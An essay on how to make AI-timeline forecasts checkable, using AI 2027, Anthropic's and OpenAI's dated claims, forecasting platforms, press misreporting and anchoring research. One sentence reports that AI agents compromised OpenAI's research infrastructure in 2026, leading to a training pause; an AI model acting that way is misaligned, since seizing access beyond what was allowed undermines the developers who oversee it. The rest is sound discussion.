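Once a company reaches the starting milestone, anyone who knows it has done so can time the steps that follow. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast gave only about a 10% chance that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher would take longer than a year. If a company had a superhuman coder for two years without getting a superhuman AI researcher, that would be strong evidence against the forecast. The forecast's later steps are much harder to refute because its 80% range for superintelligence extended past 2100.

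A correct early step also wouldn't vouch for a later one, as Tadepalli argued about the jump from SAR to TED-AI.

The test also comes late. If a takeoff lasts ten months and its first step takes five, a government that waits to see whether that step goes as forecast will have only five months left to act.

### Scoring a forecast with an "if" in it

Forecasting platforms can score conditional claims. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that superintelligence will arrive within twelve months of the first SAR. The platform sets a deadline for the SAR, say the end of 2028, and names someone to decide whether and when each event happened. If there is no SAR by the deadline, the platform cancels the question. If there is one in June 2028, the platform waits until June 2029 and scores her forecast.

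A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Her 70% would score (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if superintelligence came in time and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it didn't.

Cancelling the question still lets her avoid being scored if the SAR never comes. To prevent this, the platform can also ask her how likely an SAR is by the end of 2028. If she answers 80% and none arrives by then, that forecast scores 0.64, a bad result. Her two answers commit her to a 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% chance that both events happen on schedule, and the platform can settle both questions by the end of 2029.

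The second question must stay open for a full twelve months after the last date on which an SAR could start the count. If it closed at the end of 2028, an SAR in October would leave less than three months for superintelligence to follow, and only an extremely fast takeoff could produce a "yes".

In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked forecasters on the platform Metaculus to estimate the time between the first weak AGI, a less demanding standard than full AGI, and the first superintelligent AI. Forecasters can spread their probability over gaps from about a day to fifty years, and leave some for longer gaps. The median answer was 42.2 months in late 2024, fell to 29.9 by mid-2025, and stood at 32.6 that autumn, with 332 people taking part.

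Those medians come from wide distributions. In mid-2025, the middle half of the Metaculus distribution ran from eight months to ten years, and forecasters gave a 12% chance to a gap of more than fifty years. The median also depends on the endpoint. Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) counts from the same start to a superintelligent "oracle", roughly a system that answers questions instead of acting in the world. Its median in autumn 2025 was 22.4 months, ten months shorter.

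Metaculus will close casens's question in 2150 and has scheduled its resolution for 2200. The question could resolve much earlier if both events happen soon, but if the gap between them is long, nobody who made a forecast in 2021 will be alive when it resolves.

Its starting point isn't settled either. On a separate Metaculus question, the median date for the first weakly general AI was September 2027. That question counts a system only once its developer has announced it publicly. This rule gives the judge something to look for, but it can distort the measured interval. If a company kept its system secret for eight months and superintelligence came twenty months after the system was built, the public record would show a gap of only twelve months.

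The prediction market Manifold instead uses a monthly poll to set the starting point for its question on whether AGI and superintelligence will come six months apart or less. Manifold's users vote on whether weak AGI exists. The poll doesn't define AGI, because its creator preferred a consensus to arbitrary criteria picked by one person. When the market opened in 2024, a third of the voters thought weak AGI already existed, and the trend pointed to a consensus in February 2025. That is 31 months before the Metaculus date, a difference almost as long as the gap Metaculus forecasters expected between weak AGI and superintelligence.

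### Who would notice?

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found few lessons in old forecasts of events ten or more years ahead. Forecasters had often worded their predictions too loosely to judge, and the information needed to check even the precise ones could be hard to find. For a scenario that starts with automated AI research, most of that information is inside a few companies.

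The start may also be gradual. Mowshowitz accepts that recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI, won't begin at an exact moment. A month or two of uncertainty about the start matters to a reader timing a ten-month takeoff, though it hardly matters for a story whose dates may be wrong by years.

A 2026 disagreement about Anthropic suggests how such a threshold might look from outside. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the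 company's leading indicators.

If a scenario's clock started when AI doubled the speed of research, people outside Anthropic would have read "not yet" and concluded that the clock hadn't started. People with the private report could have argued either way over a difference of 0.03, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

Outside evaluators reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Lifland and colleagues based their SAR forecast largely on METR's report, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind that report. The forecast therefore depends on material that most people who want to check it can't see.

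People without inside access can instead test the models that companies release. But the METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A company may also have stronger models that it hasn't released.

### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

Adding a date doesn't by itself make a claim checkable. In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House recommendations for an AI action plan, which included a forecast of when powerful AI would arrive. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in late 2025, compares Anthropic's different wordings of the forecast. In a blog post, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".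 In the submission, it wrote that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and that they would be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029.

If there is no powerful AI by July 2027, the first statement will be wrong. The second can't be wrong, because something that "could" happen may also not happen. The third will have another year and a half to come true.

Greenblatt took the first version, read it as roughly a 50% forecast, and tried to turn it into something a person could check. From Amodei's description of powerful AI, he inferred that it should be able to automate, fully or almost fully:

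- AI research and development;
- the scientific research that people can do remotely, at any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields;
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt would count the forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. This test is generous, because AI that had automated its own development but couldn't do most office work would pass it, although Anthropic had described more capable AI. He thought employees of AI companies would find the first item relatively easy to judge, while the public might have to wait if a company didn't release its best system. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

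Greenblatt also wanted a way to find out sooner. The only earlier prediction he knew of was Amodei's in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt thought this had not come true, though he found the matter complicated. The prediction had a number and a deadline but wasn't a good guide to powerful AI. In late 2025, AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff added to its projects, yet the staff reported that AI made them only 20–40% faster.

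So Greenblatt created the missing checkpoints himself by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027* to fit Anthropic's date. He judged that the real world in October 2025 was about where the scenario had been in June, four months earlier. From that point, the scenario took 27 months to reach something like powerful AI, in September 2027. Anthropic's forecast of March 2027 left 17 months, so he shortened the timeline to about 60% of its length.

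| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Engineering tasks of about an hour and a half |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | All or nearly all research engineering |
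| February 2027 | | All or nearly all AI research |
| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look like the March row. Readers who reject the table's dates can still test its pace by counting from a milestone. Between March and September the speed-up doubles about every four months, so they can start when engineers reach a speed-up of 1.8 and check whether it reaches 5 six months later.

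The speed-ups Anthropic's staff reported were close to the table or ahead of it. *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, quoted a commentator on figures Anthropic published in November 2025, in which heavy users of its AI reported a median speed-up of 2 and a mean above 3. The commentator suspected that these figures were inflated but thought that, if taken at face value, they meant even Greenblatt's compressed timeline had underestimated progress. Someone else replied that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Heavy users also probably gain more than their colleagues. By August 2026, Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4, which is between the table's June and September rows.

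METR's estimate gives another rough check. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI had made overall AI progress 70% faster. Greenblatt had guessed that it would take engineers working ten times as fast to produce a speed-up of about that size. His guess would therefore put Anthropic's engineers at ten times their normal speed, double the September figure. That is probably too high, because AI also helps with parts of research other than engineering, so the engineers needn't have sped up so much.

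Evidence about what AI can do by itself is less favourable to the forecast. Over six months at OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. That is a long way from doing tasks that take many months without help. However, the figure comes from OpenAI, not Anthropic, and includes models from early in the period.

In December 2026 Anthropic's forecast is therefore still unresolved, and on Greenblatt's reading it has almost seven months left. He had written that if both columns came true through June, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. At best, only the first column came true. But his own slower forecast has also missed. By extending METR's trend, he predicted that AI would manage three-hour tasks at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

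In January 2026, Amodei thought powerful AI could be one to two years away. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it was likely if AI's scaling laws, the link between more computing power and greater ability, held for "only a year or two longer", which gives mid-2027 to mid-2028. Since March 2025, the near end of his window has moved later by about seven months and the far end by more than a year. A forecast of "a year or two" can never fail if its author keeps repeating it, so a grader should grade each version separately. Because a forecast with a 50% chance should fail half the time, Greenblatt asked Anthropic only to admit the error and change its mind to some degree if July 2027 arrives without powerful AI.

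### OpenAI's intern

One of OpenAI's target dates has already arrived. *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that chief executive Sam Altman set two targets in October 2025, an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The Information described the same dates, from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as a very specific prediction, but Pachocki had called them internal goals and said OpenAI might be "quite wrong" about the timing. The difference between a goal and a prediction matters to a grader because a company can miss a goal by changing its priorities, without having misjudged the technology.

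On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had met the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

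The definition is reasonable, since human interns also get well-defined tasks and close supervision, but it sets no success rate and no limit on how much help the system may have. A system could arguably qualify if it finished a third of its few-day tasks, with a researcher correcting it several times on each.

Much of the evidence OpenAI published is about how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August the research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, but is little evidence of how many researchers they could replace. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown a lot. Agents' success rates are more relevant. They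 had generally risen since January across several levels of difficulty, though OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. It called its measurements preliminary.

An outsider can therefore accept that OpenAI's agents had become much more useful and still not know whether they met the goal. The deadline was clear and the event fairly clear, but only OpenAI could judge whether it had happened.

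OpenAI's goal for March 2028 could cause more confusion, because OpenAI now describes an automated researcher that works "under human supervision", while Lifland and colleagues' SAR would not need human researchers. OpenAI might announce an automated AI researcher on time while people still choose its projects. A reader who started a takeoff clock from that announcement would be counting from a weaker system than the one the AI Futures Project means.

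### Writing a claim that can fail

Whether a scenario counts from a calendar date or a milestone, a checkable claim needs a defined event, a judge and a deadline. A forecaster using a calendar date could write: "By 31 December 2027, at least one company will have AI that can do all its AI research without human help, at least as fast as its human researchers could. [Named outside evaluator], who has access to the company, will decide whether this has happened. I give this a 60% probability." If the forecast is wrong, a grader can use the probability to judge how bad the miss was.

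A forecast that counts from a milestone needs two deadlines, one for the milestone and one for the outcome: "If the evaluator finds that a company reached this milestone by the end of 2028, I give a 70% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks within twelve months of the date the company reached it. I give an 80% chance that the milestone comes by the end of 2028, and if it doesn't, that counts as a miss." The evaluator has to determine when the company reached the milestone, because a report may come months later, and must say in advance how long to wait for evidence.

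A forecast that uses calendar dates may also need a condition. Lifland and colleagues expect an SAR in 2027 only if nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. In summer 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Few people would call that substantial, but a six-month pause across the industry clearly would be. A forecaster should decide in advance whether a three-month pause at one company would void her forecast or whether a missed date would still count as an error.

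## What readers do with a date

*AI 2027* reached a much larger audience than forecasts usually do. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and a YouTube video about it later drew millions of views. People who hear of a scenario this way may remember little besides its year.

### How "somewhat slower" became a delay

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He added that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published and were now a bit longer still.

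In January 2026, soon after the team released the AI Futures Model, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for the end of the world. The Irish Examiner ran the Guardian's story under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In the Daily Mirror's headline, an expert revealed "exactly how long is left". In the trade press, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) introduced Kokotajlo as a "leading AI doomsayer".

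The Guardian's reporter was more careful than the headline, explaining that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess, that some of the authors had expected a later date, and that the new forecast gave no date for the destruction of humanity. The article also quoted Kokotajlo's remark about having had longer timelines at publication. Only someone who read the whole article could work out that the delay was smaller than it looked.

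Inc. magazine's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) wrongly reported that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. It also said he now expected superintelligence in 2034. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and AI kills everyone in only one of the two endings, in mid-2030.

The AI Futures Project replied with a list of the mistakes:

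- The Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were confident about 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the authors' old mode with a run of the new model at median settings. The Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- The same four newspapers had mistaken Lifland's result for Kokotajlo's.

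Comparing a mode with a median can suggest a delay when nobody has changed their mind. The forecaster in the lognormal example could give her mode, September 2027, in one interview and her median, October 2028, in the next. Her AGI forecast would appear to have moved 13 months later.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had also changed their minds, but less than the headlines suggested. In the table, a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as it does for the AI Futures Project.

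| What the reader compares | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scenario's title and Inc.'s date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |

The authors took some of the blame, calling the comparison of modes and medians "tricky" because they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently. The title made matters worse, since a year with no range looks like a forecast of that year. Reporters used the word "predicted", but so did the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2040* says "we predicted" either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. But the title can't explain a doomsday in April 2027, or a mix-up between two forecasters' settings.

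Kokotajlo also corrected the year in a 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, interrupting himself to say that his guess was now more like 2028. Douthat replied that an extra year of human civilisation was very exciting. Kokotajlo then went back to describing what the scenario "predicts".

Some readers suspected bad faith. When Kokotajlo said online that his 50% date was now the end of 2028, one of them asked whether the scenario had honestly reflected his opinions. He answered that he had thought the timeline was as short as the scenario's, and that the team had finished the draft in December and then spent months editing it.

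Ten months after the stories about a delay, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*, an article for the military news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". Someone who followed only the headlines would have seen the date move from 2027 to 2034 and back to 2027. The AI Futures Project had anticipated some of this, and used the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" for its April update, which moved the dates earlier.

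Forecasters and their critics shorten forecasts too, as journalists do. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues titled their update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which leaves out their condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Tadepalli, an informed critic, correctly reported their 35–65% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027, then summed it up as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". He footnoted this summary, but it is much easier to repeat than the range. Mowshowitz worried that some people were already treating superintelligence in 2027 "as a baseline scenario rather than a possibility".

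### The argument over the title

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought from the start that the title *AI 2027* was a mistake. In the discussion under his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), he wrote that the title was "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term gains, at the expense of more cooperative people. He had not complained earlier because he didn't expect it to have any effect.

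Kokotajlo was surprised. The team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project, and Kokotajlo was fairly confident they would have picked another title if Yudkowsky had objected. Yudkowsky noted this as a possible error on his part.

Some of the damage Yudkowsky described would fall on people who never mentioned 2027. Another commenter described *AI 2027*, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 as work by some of the most prominent voices in AI safety. He thought that if their dates proved much too early, forecasters who argued for later dates would deserve credit. A different critic feared that by 2028 the public would take AI alignment about as seriously as it took the 2012 apocalypse theory in 2013. Lifland called this a very reasonable concern.

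The title also had defenders. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, argued that people who believe the danger is so close should say so loudly, so that others can treat the problem as urgent and the forecasters can be corrected if they are wrong. Another reader thought the title summed up the story cleanly and that no alternative would have attracted as much attention. Lifland, however, said that catchiness was not an explicit reason for choosing 2027.

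One commenter, who considered the team's timelines too aggressive, still thought the title hardly mattered. The commenter argued that nobody will hold the year against the team if AI has clearly stopped looking like a normal technology by the end of 2027, and that the title "AI 2029" would not have spared them criticism if it hasn't. This argument holds for a clear success or a large miss, but not for outcomes in between. If a takeoff began in 2029, people might have spent 2028 joking about the failed prophecy, and could be slower to believe a new warning when it was correct.

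Declining to name a year doesn't protect a forecaster either, because readers who want a date will calculate one from remarks that weren't meant to be that precise. Yudkowsky said he had mostly told people that nobody knew when AGI would come, but in 2017 he had made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he tweeted that parents conceiving then might have "a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. A commenter worked out that such a child would start kindergarten in September 2028, took "a fair chance" to mean 50%, and credited Yudkowsky with a median of late 2028 for human extinction.

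Lifland has both defended and criticised how the team communicated its uncertainty. In the discussion with Yudkowsky, he wrote that the scenario was obviously not a confident prediction of AGI in 2027 and that the website had clearly stated this. To another critic, he conceded that the team probably should have made its uncertainty clearer at the start, or taken the time to move the story to later dates. These positions are compatible if most readers overlook such statements on a website. The original text included notes on why the team's uncertainty increased after 2026, but visitors had to click to open them.

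That critic thought more disclaimers would not have helped, because the scenario already had enough and its format contradicted them. In his view, the footnotes, statistics, long appendices and even the typography made guesses look like established research. Lifland drafted a warning for the technical forecasts that would have said they relied "substantially on intuitive judgment". He had hesitated to add disclaimers because he feared that people unused to forecasting would dismiss the work as useless, when he thought it was informative.

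Another reader proposed putting the uncertainty in the title, as "AI 2027–2047", though he admitted that even this range was too narrow. For both Kokotajlo and Lifland, more than a hundred years separate the 10% and 90% dates for superintelligence. A title covering that span would convey their uncertainty accurately but give readers almost no idea of when to worry.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who argues for broad timelines, suggested telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Scientists usually stay silent until the evidence is strong, but Ord thought this was the wrong rule when so much is at stake and policymakers need whatever partial evidence exists. The person he was talking to agreed the wording could work for policymakers, though less well for friends.

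A broad forecast can also reassure people who should be alarmed. In Yudkowsky's post, a ship has hit an iceberg and someone is shouting for the passengers to get to the lifeboats. A man in a much more expensive suit then announces that his expert analysis gives a 10% chance of the ship sinking as early as next week. The number sounds responsible, and the passengers stay where they are. One reply objected that the comparison was unfair to Open Philanthropy, because in this case the man in the suit was also among the people doing the most to prepare for an early sinking. The example suggests that a speaker should explain what a 10% chance of disaster calls for, so that listeners don't hear "90% safe". It isn't an argument against giving an honest range, because Yudkowsky considered this forecast wrong.

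An early date may also cause the wrong kind of alarm. Another participant in the discussion recalled a private talk in 2018 whose hosts took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important enough to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. According to the Irish Examiner, Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview while discussing America's AI arms race with China. A single remark doesn't establish what he took from the scenario, but a reader who accepts its date but not its warning would have a reason to race.

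### Anchors and vivid stories

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares readers of *AI 2027* with readers of the same story without its years. Psychologists have tested the likely effects one at a time, mostly with questions unrelated to AI.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have already seen. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The 55-point difference between the anchors therefore moved the median estimate by 20 points, or 36% as much.

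If years had the same effect, readers of a scenario called "AI 2047" would expect AGI about seven years later (36% of 20) than readers of "AI 2027". The comparison is loose because the participants had no reason to think a wheel could inform them about Africa, while 2027 came from people who had studied the question for years. A reader who moves towards their date may be learning from them. The experiment shows that even an irrelevant number can shift an estimate, so some of the shift in *AI 2027*'s readers could be anchoring, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

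Adding detail to a forecast can make it seem more likely. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about events that might happen in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is only one way the first could happen. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

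The invasion gave a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to believe. *AI 2027* gives such reasons for almost every step. This finding applies to scenarios better than the one about the wheel, since the participants were forecasters judging a political story set in a named year. But they judged a single sentence, and a long scenario gives readers many more chances to find a step they don't believe.

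Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the others did. Tetlock found something similar among specialists who considered possible futures for Canada and Japan. After they worked through detailed scenarios, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The open-minded experts, who usually forecast better, were the most susceptible.

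These results bear on Kokotajlo's workshops, where several people shortened their timelines after writing them out as a story. They may have filled a gap in their reasoning, as he thought, or they may have found an early takeoff more likely because they had just spent two hours picturing one. A workshop in which half the participants wrote a story of slow progress could help separate these explanations. The two halves should end up with similar timelines if writing in detail mainly exposes bad reasoning, but each should move towards the story it wrote if picturing a story vividly makes it seem more likely.

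### Dates, delays and units

People also treat the same wait differently depending on whether it is described as a date or a delay. In 2005, Daniel Read, Shane Frederick and colleagues published experiments in which participants chose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. Some participants saw the time of each payment as a calendar date and others as a delay, such as six months. Those who saw dates were more willing to wait. Robyn LeBoeuf found the same effect in 2006 and attributed it to people paying more attention to the length of a wait when it is stated as a length.

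A made-up example shows how much using a date could matter. Suppose a person values $100 a year from now at $80 today if she thinks of the wait as "in a year" and at $90 if she thinks of it as a date. If she discounts every later year at the same rate, $100 five years away is worth $33 to her in the first case (0.8 to the fifth power) and $59 in the second, nearly twice as much.

Read and colleagues also found that when waits were described as delays, people's yearly discount rate was high for short waits and lower for longer ones. When waits were described with dates, the rate stayed roughly constant. Someone who thinks in delays is therefore more likely to keep putting things off, because next month always seems much harder than the month after it.

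This suggests that "March 2027" may weigh more with a reader than "in about two years" would have in April 2025. The evidence is weaker for milestones. The participants chose between sums of money that they could count on receiving, whereas an AI takeoff is an uncertain event that many readers dread. The participants also knew when each delay began, but a reader does not know when "six months after a superhuman coder" begins. None of these experiments tested a delay with an unknown start.

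The unit of time matters too. In experiments from 2015, Neil Lewis and Daphna Oyserman asked people to imagine saving for a retirement either 30 years or 10,950 days away, or for a child's education either 18 years or 6,570 days away. People who read the time in days planned to start saving four times sooner. Smaller units apparently made the future feel closer. *AI 2027* narrates its takeoff month by month, which may make 2027 feel nearer than a single chapter on the year would. Again, the participants had a fixed date and a familiar goal, and they reported only what they planned to do.

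### Asking for a year or asking for a chance

The most relevant evidence comes from a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence". The survey defined this as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance of its arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others estimated the chance that it would arrive within fixed numbers of years.

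The two forms of the question drew different answers, though both should reveal the same beliefs. Researchers asked when the chance of arrival would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the chance of arrival within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. A journalist could accurately report the same survey as "experts see even odds by 2056" using the first answer, or "experts doubt AI will match humans by 2056" using the second.

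No one knows which form of the question better reflects what researchers think. Perhaps asking for a year leads people to picture the event happening, while asking about a fixed date leads them to think of obstacles. A scenario writer who asks "which year?" may get an earlier answer than one who asks "how likely is it by 2027?" She can check her own forecast for this effect by answering both questions before choosing a title. The survey measured how experts make forecasts, not how the public reads them, so the effect of the wording on readers' beliefs remains untested.

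Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by randomly giving people the original *AI 2027*, a version with a range in the title, or a version that replaces the years with "Year 1", "Year 2" and so on. They could then ask readers how likely AGI is by 2030 and what the authors had predicted, and repeat both questions a month later. If answers had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point difference between two versions would require about 565 readers per version, a small fraction of the number who visited the scenario's website.

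### "After AGI"

A scenario without dates avoids most of these problems, but readers can still dismiss it. If it places an event "within ten months of a superhuman coder," readers who think there will never be one can ignore it, and those who expect one in 2060 can leave the problem to the next generation.

Suppose a writer gives a 60% chance that superintelligence will follow within two years of automated AI research, but doesn't say how likely automated research is by 2030. A reader who thinks that likelihood is 90% will conclude that there is a 54% chance that automated research arrives by 2030 and superintelligence follows within two years. For a reader who thinks it is 10%, the chance is 6%. Nearly all the difference in how worried they are comes from their estimates of the probability the writer omitted.

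Readers may also disagree about what the milestone is. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French AI safety organisation SaferAI, said in the Irish Examiner in January 2026 that the term "AGI" had made sense when AI could only play chess or Go, but meant less now that systems were already quite general. Some readers could therefore think the period "after AGI" began last year, and others that it will never begin.

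Even careful definitions may not fix this. In the 2023 survey, the median date for AGI was 2047 when experts were asked when machines could do every task, and 2116 when they were asked about every occupation. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do all the tasks should be able to do all the jobs. If experts give such different dates for two nearly equivalent definitions, a precise footnote in a scenario is unlikely to make members of the public start the clock at the same point.

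A milestone that is hard to imagine may also seem unlikely. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues, students read about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Those who imagined catching it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to get it than students who had only read about it. Those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as a malfunctioning nervous system, thought they were less likely to get it than the students who had only read about it. A reader who struggles to picture "AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" might likewise take the difficulty as a sign that it won't happen. A writer can make the milestone easier to picture by describing it in ordinary scenes, which doesn't require giving a year.

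Other people often attach a date to an undated scenario. Amodei's essay popularised the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" for powerful AI, and in March 2025 Anthropic added a date, early 2027. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post remembered the phrase as Anthropic's official prediction for that date. He had also heard that Amodei once predicted AGI by 2024, but he couldn't find a source and asked others to correct him if he had misremembered.

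Some readers judge the story separately from its date. In January 2026, a science blogger called the timeline of *AI 2027* a small objection, though it was the part he had seen experts criticise most. He invited readers to add 20 years and ask whether they felt much better. He still thought the amount of time mattered, because people need time to anticipate the problems and look for solutions.

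## How the choice of clock shapes the story and the plans drawn from it

Adding 20 years to *AI 2027*, as the science blogger suggested, would require changing the story as well as the dates. By 2047 Americans would have voted in five more presidential elections, and China might have learned to make the most advanced chips. A writer who uses calendar dates has to account for such changes, while one who starts at a milestone can leave them out but will have less to say about who is in charge at that point.

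### Events that don't speed up

Even if AI does a year's research in a month, an American president still serves four years, a chip factory takes years to build, and diplomats need time to negotiate. *AI 2027* divides its takeoff into month-long chapters, which are too short for these slow processes to advance much. In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, an August 2026 interview, Kokotajlo said AI becomes so important in the story that "the history of the world becomes the history of AI". He and his co-authors could begin 2027 with the government and factories they expected to exist and then concentrate on AI, which they couldn't have done if the takeoff had lasted six years.

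Dated chapters also let critics say exactly where they disagree. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, went through the scenario period by period. He fully agreed with the chapter on mid-2025. Overall, he expected China to be more formidable and progress to be slightly slower, because companies would hit more bottlenecks. His comments partly turned into a scenario of his own. Readers of Amodei's essay can dispute its interval of five to ten years, but they can't identify the month when the story goes wrong.

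The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises start at a milestone and add a date afterwards. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo said the team had run about 100 of them. Most begin a few months before AI automates AI research, which the team has placed in 2027, 2028, 2029 or 2030. The players cover roughly a year in six or seven turns. Usually the United States and China race each other, other countries notice the danger late, and leaders let AI improve itself so they can keep up with their rivals. The plot therefore seems to work in several years, but this is weak evidence that it is realistic, because the same team designed the exercises and used some of them to write *AI 2027*.

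### Moving the takeoff to 2029

Moving the takeoff in *AI 2027* from 2027 to 2029 would not change the order in which AI gains capabilities. AI would still automate coding first, then the rest of AI research, and then surpass humans at everything else.

Starting the takeoff in January 2029 would require rewriting the scenario's politics. A president takes office that month, so some of the officials handling the takeoff might be days into their jobs. Voters would already have had a chance to choose between candidates' AI policies, whereas in the original scenario superintelligence arrives almost a year before the election.

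The writer would also have to re-estimate America's lead over China. Kokotajlo put it at about six months in August 2026. By 2029, export controls could have widened it, or espionage and Chinese investment could have removed it. If China had caught up, an American company could no longer pause for a few months and stay ahead.

More computing power would probably shorten the takeoff. If the leading company's projected 10 million H100 chips in 2027 kept growing 3.4 times a year, it would have about 116 million by 2029. Kokotajlo guessed on the Lawfare podcast that research goes about three times as fast with ten times as much computing power. By that rule, a ten-month takeoff would shrink to about three months, or to about five months if computing power only doubled each year. Neither estimate includes the effect of the extra research accumulated by then, which would lengthen the takeoff.

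### Seven years to fill

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (Dean, 2025) describes a takeoff that starts much later. Romeo Dean, a co-author of both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, wrote it over three Sundays. Fourteen half-year chapters, covering 2026 to 2032, come before AI fully automates coding. They describe factories, robots, unemployment and elections. JD Vance becomes president in January 2029 and wins again in 2032, when AI is the most important issue. By then China has about 200 million robots and the United States about 40 million.

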